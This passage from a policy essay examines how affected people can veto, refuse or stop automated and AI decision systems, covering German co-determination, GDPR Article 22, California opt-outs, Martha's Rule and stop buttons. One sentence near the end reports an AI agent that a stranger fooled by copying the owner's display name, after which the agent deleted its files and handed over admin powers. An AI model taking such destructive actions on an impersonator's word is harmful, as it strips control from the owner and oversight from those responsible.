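German law sets no fixed period for agreeing on monitoring technology, and employers complain about the delay. Their federation wants time limits and, in urgent cases, the power for employers to act provisionally without the works council. In *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), the Federal Government asked employers and unions to propose ways to introduce software faster while respecting co-determination. There was no concrete bill that July, according to the law firm Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026). In December, employers and unions agreed on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

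The employers are right that an open-ended wait can end a useful project, but the length of a deadline matters less than what happens when it passes. If silence counts as consent, the deployer gains by handing over documents late, so the deadline should run only from the date the file is complete. Treating silence as refusal lets representatives block a system by never meeting. Sending the case to an independent board when the deadline passes avoids both problems.

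A veto loses much of its force when an agency can use a technology before seeking approval. In March 2024, San Francisco voters let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. By then officers have grown used to the tool, and the city can't undo the surveillance that has already happened.

Another option is to divide the decision into stages. Kuttner (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, calls for a compulsory sequence of demonstration, proof of concept, pilot and roll-out. If representatives can refuse at each stage, they can approve a small trial quickly without committing to a full roll-out. The DGB suggests a traffic-light system that sorts AI uses by risk, which would let representatives spend their time on the uses that need it.

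### What happens after a refusal

| Arrangement | What the deployer may do after a refusal |
|---|---|
| German works council, monitoring technology | Wait for a conciliation committee, which can approve the system or set conditions |
| German works council, AI in working procedures | Proceed after consulting, unless another right applies |
| Austrian works council, monitoring that touches human dignity | Nothing, because no board can replace the consent |
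| City council under a surveillance ordinance | Revise the proposal or persuade lawmakers to change the ordinance |
| Nevada, nuclear waste repository | Ask Congress to override the veto |
| Indigenous people under the UN Declaration | Whatever national law allows |
| Union with a collective agreement | Whatever the agreement allows, subject to arbitration or a strike |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Proceed |

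Germany's conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair, whom the labour court appoints if the sides can't agree on one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. If one side refuses to appoint members or stays away, the others can decide without it. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays the committee's costs.

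The employer therefore can't override the works council's veto, but three members of the five-person committee can. This is a sensible answer to the holdout problem, and to the law firm Luther's complaint that some councils obstruct software purely to use their rights. A council with no good reason for refusing has little to gain except delay from taking the case to a neutral chair.

Austria is stricter. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) reports that monitoring systems that affect human dignity are unlawful without the works council's consent. An absolute veto makes sense for a narrow class of serious intrusions, but if it applied to every software update, reaching agreement would take a great deal of time and effort.

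Nevada's experience shows why a neutral body should decide a deadlock. Its governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain repository in April 2002, and by July both houses of Congress had voted to override him. Congress had democratic authority, but it was not neutral, because the other states had good reason to want the waste in Nevada. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Washington, and its political allies eventually stopped the project. Federal funding ended in 2011, and the repository has never opened.

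The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) says states must consult a people through its own institutions "in order to obtain" free, prior and informed consent to projects on its land. Free means without coercion, and prior means before approval. The declaration is stricter about relocation and the storage of hazardous materials, which it prohibits without consent. It does not bind states by itself, so a people usually needs national law to enforce a refusal. In the Philippines, a 1997 law bars agencies from licensing projects on ancestral land without a certificate that the community consented.

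### A veto for benefit claimants

Suppose the benefits agency wants to replace its caseworkers' checks with the AI, subject to yearly approval by a panel of 15 claimants. Drawing all 15 by lot would be a mistake. Even if the AI's 1,800 wrong flags a year fell on 1,800 different households, these would be only 3.6% of claimant households. A random panel would then have a 58% chance (0.964¹⁵) of including nobody from a wrongly flagged household. The agency could instead draw eight members by lot, reserve five seats for people it had wrongly investigated, and let claimants' organisations choose two.

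The panel could refuse on any of three grounds:

- more than 20% of flags in a pilot are wrong
- one group's rate of wrong flags is over twice that of everyone else
- the agency removes a check that comes before suspension

With an error rate of 15%, the AI passes on the first ground but could still fail on the second. If a region with 5,000 of the 50,000 households received 60 of the 150 wrong flags, 1.2% of its households would be wrongly flagged each month, against 0.2% elsewhere. The overall figure would hide this difference, as HMRC's did for Northern Ireland. The third ground would have let claimants object when HMRC postponed its payroll check.

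The panel might have 60 days from receiving the full pilot results. Caseworkers would keep working during that time, so waiting would cost less than the $850,000 a month in undue payments that the AI could stop. If they already catch 600 of the 850 ineligible households, the first month of delay leaves 250 households with an extra $1,000 each. The agency eventually recovers 60% of that $250,000, so it loses $100,000. Later months cost more as uncaught households accumulate, which is a good reason for a deadline.

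If the panel refuses approval or misses the deadline, the case would go to a board with two members from each side and an independent chair. The agency could not switch the system on until the board ruled. The board could approve the AI only for some regions, or require a caseworker to check every flag. Even a good panel will sometimes approve a system that a particular household has strong reasons to avoid.

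## Giving individuals notice and a right to refuse automated decisions

A right of refusal lets such a household ask for a caseworker to decide its case, regardless of how the claimants' panel voted. But people can only refuse a decision if they know it is coming, and the families in the child benefit scheme got their first sign too late to refuse.

### What people need to know, and when

A useful notice tells people that a system will make or shape a decision about them, which data it uses, how to refuse, and what will happen if they do. The last item is easy to leave out, but it may matter most because few people will give up a quick automated answer for an unknown alternative. The deployer should send the notice, since the developer seldom knows who the decisions will affect. It should arrive early enough for people to act on it, but not so early that they forget it.

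The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notice of automated decisions at the wrong time for many people. Organisations that make fully automated decisions must explain the logic and likely consequences, but if they collect data directly from someone, the explanation is due when they collect it. A bank can therefore put the notice in the privacy policy that a customer skims when opening an account, years before the bank's software closes the account.

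Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act covers more systems. Deployers of the Act's listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, must tell people that they are subject to such a system, even if it only assists a human decision-maker. But the article sets no deadline for this notice and gives people no right to refuse. It also does not apply yet. It is one of the postponed high-risk duties, for which a deal in May 2026 provided fixed starting dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

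Some American laws require notice shortly before the decision. In Illinois, employers who want AI to analyse a video interview must tell the applicant beforehand, explain how the AI works and get consent. However, they need not offer another kind of interview, so an applicant who declines may simply lose the chance of the job. (Colorado has its own law, which the section on appeals covers.)

New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least 10 business days before using an automated hiring tool. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found notices from only 13. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so neither researchers nor applicants can tell whether an employer without a notice is breaking it.

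### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would normally qualify, while recommending a film would not. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
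- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

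These exceptions take away much of the power to refuse. If the organisation needs a person's consent, that person can avoid the automated decision by withholding it. Under the contract exception, the organisation may automate the decision, and the person can only ask for a human afterwards, which is closer to an appeal. If parliament authorised the benefits agency to suspend payments automatically, households would have no right under Article 22 to refuse.

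The word "solely" seemed to offer another way to avoid the rule, since one company could calculate a score and another could act on it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would get no explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation for a decision it had not made.

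The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, so people who never received a notice do not lose protection by staying silent.

The SCHUFA case could matter to a benefits agency where an AI flags cases and a caseworker decides whether to suspend benefits. If caseworkers approve 990 of 1,000 flags after a glance at each, the agency would struggle to show that they do not draw strongly on the AI. It would have a much better argument if they read the files and rejected 200. The court gave no percentage, so approval rates between these two examples are open to dispute.

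### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for negotiation among member states' governments, includes the Commission's wording for Article 22. The Commission would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them in the same three situations. It also wanted automation to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

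The second change matters more. Data protection authorities take the view that automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work, so a lender with competent loan officers has trouble using the contract exception. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could automate every decision and reserve its loan officers for people who complain.

The governments at first seemed to reject this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a February compromise from which the changes to Article 22 "appear to have been removed." But part of the proposal came back in April. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a new version that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but included a recital, part of the law's preamble, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract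 even if automation is not the only way to make it.

The Council of the EU (2026) circulated the next draft in May. It again started from the right not to be subject to automated decisions and kept the right to human intervention. The draft's recital can guide judges but cannot override an article, so it is weaker than what the Commission wanted. The result could still be much the same for a loan applicant, because the lender would point to the recital and the applicant would have to ask for human intervention after being refused.

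The May draft would keep the notice requirement for businesses that make automated decisions under Article 22, though it would excuse some other small businesses from telling customers what they probably already know.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Talks between the governments and Parliament can begin only then. Parliament's position may be quite different, as its members have proposed over 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to *Ranking* by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

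### Permission in the UK, opt-outs in California

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. They permit most significant automated decisions without requiring a contract, a specific law or consent, though the organisation still needs a general legal basis for using the data.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on such decisions when they use sensitive data. For other solely automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they can change which decisions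 the rules cover without a new Act.

A British claimant can demand human review after an automated suspension, but usually not before it. Even parents in Northern Ireland who knew that airline records missed their journeys home would have had no right to a payroll check before their payments stopped.

California starts from a right to opt out. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare must give people a notice before using it, explaining how the technology works and how the business will decide about anyone who opts out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days, and it may not retaliate.

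The right to opt out has large exceptions. A business need not offer it if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so a Californian refused a loan by software may well be able to appeal but not opt out. A business also need not offer it for decisions about hiring, admissions, work assignments or pay if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules do not apply when a person who understands the system's output reviews it along with other information and has authority to change the decision. They cover only businesses, so a state benefits agency does not have to follow them.

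Several other states let people opt out of profiling for major decisions. Virginia is one, but its law exempts banks and does not protect people as employees or job applicants, so it excludes many of the decisions people would most want to refuse.

### What makes a refusal real

A person who refuses an automated decision needs access to a human who can grant the same outcomes. If the AI can approve a loan of $20,000, the loan officer must be able to as well. The officer must also assess the evidence afresh, because simply agreeing with the AI's score would leave the applicant subject to the automated decision she refused.

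People should be able to refuse an automated decision without penalty. A higher fee is an obvious penalty, but suspicion can be as harmful. If people with clean records accept the automated check because it is quicker, the deployer may assume that anyone who refuses has something to hide. More honest people then accept to avoid looking guilty, which makes refusal look even more suspicious. To prevent this, the deployer could keep the refusal out of the file that the human decision-maker sees and bar its systems from using refusal as evidence of risk.

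The GDPR makes requests under Article 22 free of charge, unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The governments' May draft would add that a request can be abusive if someone makes it with the intention of burdening a public authority. This is reasonable for a person who sends the same letter 300 times. It would be worrying if an agency could use it against a claimants' group that urged every member to ask for a caseworker, since each member would be making one ordinary request.

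Delay can take away a person's right to refuse an automated decision, even if no one formally denies it. A couple whose offer on a house lapses on Friday cannot wait three weeks for a loan officer. A human decision can take longer than an automated one, but it has to come before the opportunity is lost.

Finally, the choice has to be easy to see, and the deployer must not keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. In its proposals on cookies, the European Commission acknowledges that people may accept cookies just to make the banners stop. The proposals would require a single-click way to refuse and then bar new requests for six months. According to Rudl, the governments favour four months in their October position, and Germany wanted three. Automated decisions need the same kind of rule, preferably with a longer interval. California makes businesses wait at least 12 months before asking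 someone who opted out to reconsider.

### How many people refuse

Good figures on people refusing automated decisions about loans, jobs or benefits are hard to find, and California's opt-out has not started. The best available evidence comes from choices about personal data. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied an American scheme that lets people opt out of targeted advertising. England and Australia have run opt-outs for health records, and since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

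| Choice | What happens if people do nothing | Who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising, US | Companies target them | Users behind 0.23% of ads shown |
| Use of health records for research and planning, England | The health service may share the records | About 5% of patients |
| National digital health record, Australia | The government creates a record | About 10% by the 2019 deadline |
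| Tracking by iPhone apps | The app has to ask, and may not track without permission | Half or more, by most industry estimates |

The advertising opt-out was obscure and awkward to use, whereas Apple showed people a question with two buttons. People also care about different things, and letting an app track you is not much like letting software judge your mortgage application, so these rates cannot predict how many people would refuse an AI decision. But they suggest that a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people are content. A deployer that reports a 0.2% opt-out rate should also have to report how many people saw the choice and how many of those who started opting out finished.

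Suppose the benefits agency asks each of the 1,000 households that the AI flags in a month whether it wants a caseworker to decide before any suspension. If households refused automated decisions at the advertising rate, caseworkers would get about two cases a month. At England's rate they would get 50, and at Apple's 500 or more.

### Are human decisions any better?

A person who refuses an AI decision may get a worse one from a human. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding whom to release before trial. In the simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The Amsterdam caseworkers whom Smart Check was meant to replace were not very accurate either.

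This is a strong reason not to abolish such systems on the assumption that people are fairer, but a weaker reason to deny individuals a choice. A system can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about someone whose life does not fit the data, and that person may be the only one who knows it. The family who missed their flight to Italy could have explained the error in one phone call. An honest notice would give the error rates for both the automated system and caseworkers and let people choose between them, so that someone who got a worse result from a caseworker would at least have chosen that risk.

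Some automated decisions must be made too quickly to let people refuse them first. A car's emergency braking can't wait for a human, and a bank has to block a stolen card before the next purchase. People affected by these decisions need any mistakes corrected quickly afterwards.

For most benefits and credit decisions, the cost of a human decision depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose all 1,000 flagged households refuse the automated decision, including the 850 that are not entitled to the money. If caseworkers decide within three days, the agency overpays each ineligible household by about $100, or $85,000 in total, and never recovers $34,000 (40%) of it. The caseworkers' time, at two hours a case and $40 an hour, costs another $80,000. The total of $114,000 is less than the $170,000 the agency would lose from a 14-day pause. Prompt checks would also protect eligible households that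 never reply, as long as caseworkers can find the facts in payroll or school records.

This calculation assumes the agency has enough staff. If its caseworkers could do only 500 checks a month, it would have a backlog of 500 after the first month, and a new case would wait another month for a decision. The agency would then be tempted to discourage refusals, even though the delay came from promising checks without hiring enough caseworkers to do them.

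### The people who do not refuse

When one person refuses an automated decision, the system stays the same for everyone else. If 10% of the wrongly flagged households asked for a caseworker and got the right decision, the AI would still be wrong about the other 135 each month. As with a pause, the people least able to respond would get no help. The agency may also get fewer complaints once the 10% have opted out, even though the AI is no better.

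This is a good argument against relying on refusal alone, but taking the right away would expose the 10% as well. It would be better to make refusals useful to the others. For each region, the agency could publish the number of refusals, any reasons people chose to give, and how often the caseworker disagreed with the AI. In the region that receives 60 of the 150 wrong flags, caseworkers would overturn far more of the AI's flags than elsewhere. The claimants' panel could treat that as grounds for reopening its approval before the year is up.

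Some people who bear the risk of AI decisions, such as pedestrians near driverless cars, will never be offered a decision they can refuse. Protecting them requires a power over the system itself that can be used even while it is running.

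## Letting affected people stop a system in operation

Someone on the street may see that a driverless car is about to do harm. Since the nineteenth century, engineers and lawmakers have given people at the scene some power to stop dangerous machinery. Examples include the escalator stop button, Toyota's andon cord, stop-work authority and the legal right to refuse dangerous work, which grant this power on very different terms.

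### Four ways to stop dangerous work

| Power | Who may act | On what evidence | What happens next | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator stop button | Anyone present | A danger they can see | The steps stop at once | Station staff, usually with a key |
| Andon cord | Any worker on the assembly line | Anything abnormal, such as a part that does not fit | A team leader comes, and the line stops if the problem lasts | The team leader |
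| Stop-work authority on US offshore rigs | Anyone working there | An imminent risk of death, serious injury or major environmental harm | Everyone told to stop must do so immediately | One designated person, who records the decision in writing |
| Right to refuse dangerous work, US | An employee, for their own task | A reasonable belief that the task could kill or seriously injure | The employee does not do the task | The employer, which may never have stopped the work |

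An andon is a signal board above the assembly line. A worker can pull a cord without asking permission, and the board lights up and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If they have solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the alarm. If they haven't, or if nobody comes, that section of the line stops.

Modern train alarms have the opposite default. *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of powers to halt machines and AI systems (Perez, 2026), explains that an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver rather than applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to a platform where passengers can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers then depend on someone responding. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. The alarm worked as designed, but passengers pulled it, saw no sign that anyone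 had noticed and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

The right to refuse is the weakest of the four powers because it protects only the person who uses it. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Their supervisor sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The US Supreme Court upheld their protection from punishment in 1980, but the law did not require the employer to stop the job. Ontario's law goes a little further by barring an employer from giving the refused task to someone else before an inspector has ruled, unless the employer first tells that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

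Some rules let workers recommend stopping a system but not stop it themselves. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. As Perez points out, stopping a refinery abruptly can itself cause a toxic release, and the person who notices the danger may not know how to stop it safely.

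### Why people hold back

People who have the power to stop a system may not use it. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. Ford's workers had much the same cord, but there was a long history of mistrust between the shop floor and management.

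Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had authority to stop work, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 people in April 2010. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster cited a survey of the rig owner's crews, taken a few weeks earlier, in which 46% of respondents said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Workers can also be reluctant to stop because it holds up the job. "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done," said one worker, whose remark became the title of a 2018 study of stop-work decisions in the journal *Safety Science*.

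Bystanders hold back from stopping a machine even when they have no employer to fear. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are little evidence that the campaign worked, but the faster response is what one would hope for from a cheap campaign.

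Publicity can also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. These delays are a nuisance, but it is hard to argue that passengers would be safer without alarms.

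### Martha's Rule

English hospitals provide the best-documented recent example of giving people at risk something like a power to stop a system. Martha Mills, aged 13, died in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had raised concerns about her condition, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. The National Health Service (NHS) began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024.

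NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes a process in which staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. If a patient or relative thinks the patient is deteriorating, they tell the care team first. If they still feel that nobody is responding, they can call a dedicated number, and a different team carries out a rapid review. Staff who think colleagues are ignoring a problem can use the same route. The hospital should advertise the number on posters and its website.

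A call requires someone outside the original team to review the patient, but it does not give the family a veto over treatment. The family cannot order a transfer to intensive care or block an operation, and the reviewing clinicians may decide that nothing should change. NHS England distinguishes the rule from a second opinion, which patients can seek about a diagnosis or treatment plan.

The most detailed figures are in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), which covers 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026.

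| Who called | Calls | Share of all calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 72% | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 14% | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 14% | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 100% | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer of care and another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment, such as a scan or antibiotics. About 200 of the 574 transfers were to an intensive care or high dependency unit, and most of the rest were referrals to specialists or moves to other wards and hospitals. By May the total had reached 16,160 calls, in much the same proportions. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by July, which had 1,678 calls, the most in any month so far.

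Nearly three-quarters of the other 68% of calls dealt with clinical concerns, such as late medication, or problems of communication and discharge, so it would be wrong to count them all as false alarms. The number of calls has also been manageable. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so the 1,180 calls in March came to roughly one for every 1,300 admissions. Seven NHS trusts tried the rule in emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026 and received 69 calls. According to Healthcare Today, they needed no extra clinical staff, and the NHS now plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028.

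Callers also caught problems that a scoring system had missed. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score should trigger a response automatically. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 81% of these cases the score was too low to trigger a response, but 69% of these low-scoring patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Relatives know what the patient is normally like, which the score does not measure.

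These figures do not show how many lives the rule has saved, because there is no comparison group and some of these patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, an ongoing study by the NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations, treats it as an open question whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients.

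### Who makes the call

*Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, describes an earlier independent evaluation of how hospitals were introducing the rule. The evaluation ran from November 2024 to February 2026 and included a case study of three hospital trusts, a national public survey and a review of existing evidence. Its interim findings, as summarised by Healthcare Conferences UK, suggest that success depends on the hospital's culture, the confidence of its staff, visible leadership and reliable systems, as well as a phone line. This is similar to the lesson of the Toyota and Ford cords.

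Many people do not know that the power exists. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (May 2026) reported research in which only about one in three people were familiar with the process. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule*, a small local survey of 115 people, found that 43% had heard of the rule, although many confused it with other services, including the hospital advice service. Once they understood the rule, 65% said they would feel comfortable using it, so about a third might not call even if they knew the number.

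There is less evidence on inequality. NHS England found that children under 16 accounted for a smaller share of deterioration calls than of hospital care, while people aged 65 to 74 accounted for a larger share. None of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under came from the patient. Children can rely on their parents to call, but an adult who is too ill to phone and has no visitors has nobody to call for them. The daily question helps these patients because staff go to them. When staff had asked the question, it was the reason for the call in 24% of deterioration cases.

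The NHS data also has a gap, because hospitals record demographic data, such as the patient's age and ethnicity, only for calls they classify as acute deterioration. If staff were quicker to dismiss the worries of some groups, the dismissed calls would have no demographic data. Any organisation that copies the rule for an AI system should record who calls before anyone decides whether the call was justified.

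### What has stopped AI systems so far

Perez has made the first systematic attempt to count how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each report by what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez set rules for resolving disagreements between the models and judged the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part, which left 1,213.

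In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

These categories do not include one for the people at risk. Perez's coding scheme has a field for who triggered each stop, but he does not publish the counts. Affected people were clearly behind some of the 41 court orders. One is an Italian ruling that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. Another set aside a debt that the Australian government's automated "robodebt" scheme had raised against a welfare recipient. Even if affected people had brought all 41 cases, that would be 3% of the incidents.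 They may also have prompted many of the private and official decisions by complaining, so their influence is unknown.

Perez uses "stop" loosely for some of the 241 cases. He counts Uber's suspension of its testing programme after the death of Elaine Herzberg and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, which protected other people but came too late for those already dead. He does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a toddler, because the harm was already complete. It is hard to see a clear line between this case and the other two.

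Perez examined what was missing in the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system. In 340, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had created the means. In 506 of these, nobody had the legal authority to stop the system, and in 126 the technology to do so did not exist. Perez's example of missing legal authority is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it, but despite years of criticism, no institution had the job of suspending it.

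The pattern reverses for machines that act in the physical world. Legal authority was the missing part in 92% of cases of economic harm but only 20% of cases of physical harm. For AI agents, a category in which Perez includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, it was 14%, though that figure rests on just 35 incidents. The direction still makes sense, because a benefits agency can switch off its fraud software whenever someone has the power to make it do so, whereas a bystander needs a working control on the outside of a car to stop it.

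The 80% figure is fairly robust as a description of the database, but not of AI in general, because journalists are unlikely to report an error that somebody quietly stopped. In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. After correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, those figures fall to 0.46 and 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

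The finding about legal authority is less robust. Perez's rules automatically classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove them. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Reclassifying all 331 as technical problems would cut the legal share from 80% to 28%. That would be an extreme reading, but it shows that the 80% figure depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes, and much less on systems like COMPAS.

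Existing law gives affected people little power to stop a running system. Of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a running system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but the button is for the deployer's staff. Since July 2026, a Chinese rule has given users a small power of their own by requiring providers of humanlike chatbots to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the operator to end a conversation with a user in crisis.

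### Emergency responders and driverless cars

People near a driverless car may see a danger but have no control they can use to stop the car. In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove towards hoses that San Francisco firefighters were using at a fire, and the firefighters stopped it by smashing a window.

California has since given responders better tools, under a 2024 law whose provisions on driverless cars took effect in July 2026. Companies must provide an emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in each car, so that responders can ask a remote human operator to stop or move the car. Emergency officials can also send a message marking out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Police can issue the company a notice when a car breaks traffic law, but only after the violation.

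Only officials have these powers. A pedestrian has no right to stop a car or clear a street, and must call the emergency services and wait. Even firefighters must act by instructing the company rather than controlling the cars themselves, so their power depends on how well the company's phone line and software work.

A stop button on the outside of every driverless car would help people in the car's way, but others could misuse it. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled many driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Men have also stood in front of a driverless taxi to harass a woman inside it, so a car that any stranger can stop may be more dangerous for its passenger. A more limited control could keep a stationary car from moving until a remote operator had checked the scene. That would have been enough for the firefighters once the car had stopped, and pranksters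 could do less with it.

Cruise's worst accident happened too quickly for a bystander to help by pressing a stop button. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and within seconds the taxi pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

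### What makes a stop safe to use

Pulling over is normally a good way for a car to stop, but it was a terrible one with a person underneath. The designer of a stop has to decide what state it leaves people in. Perez describes a worse case from Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters put out a fire on a parked train's locomotive and, following railway instructions, shut the engine down. But the engine had been keeping up the pressure in the air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

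The safe state of a decision system depends on what the system does. If an AI suspends benefits, families continue to be paid when it is switched off. If it approves new claims, switching it off could leave people with nothing, so the agency would need caseworkers ready to take over. A hospital has no comparable safe state, because doing nothing may be dangerous, which is a good reason for Martha's Rule to summon a doctor rather than stop treatment. The benefits agency does have one, so it could use an andon-style stop that takes effect unless someone deals with the problem in time.

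People who call for a system to be stopped should be protected from retaliation even if they turn out to be wrong. The Whirlpool workers had to show only that their fear was reasonable, and London's railway byelaws punish people who use an alarm "without reasonable cause", so they don't penalise an honest mistake. Couriers and benefit claimants need the same protection, since the deployer can cut off their income. As with refusals, the agency could keep calls to stop the system out of claimants' files. If it acts against a caller within three months of the call, it should have to prove that it had an unrelated reason.

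When the danger is physical, a stop should require almost no checking beforehand. Perez proposes that equipment controlled by an AI agent should have a manual control that anyone present can use, so that a child could turn off an overheating oven without an account or password. A remote stop needs some proof of identity. He mentions an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers to a stranger, who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's. The check should confirm who is requesting the stop, and the review can later decide whether the request was right.

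Restarting needs rules as well, and Perez found no AI law that specifies who may allow a system back into service or on what evidence. Aviation handles this much better. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return, and let each aircraft fly again only after specified repairs. The deployer's assurance alone should not be enough to restart a system, but the people who stopped it should not be able to keep it out of service indefinitely.

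### A stop line for benefit claimants

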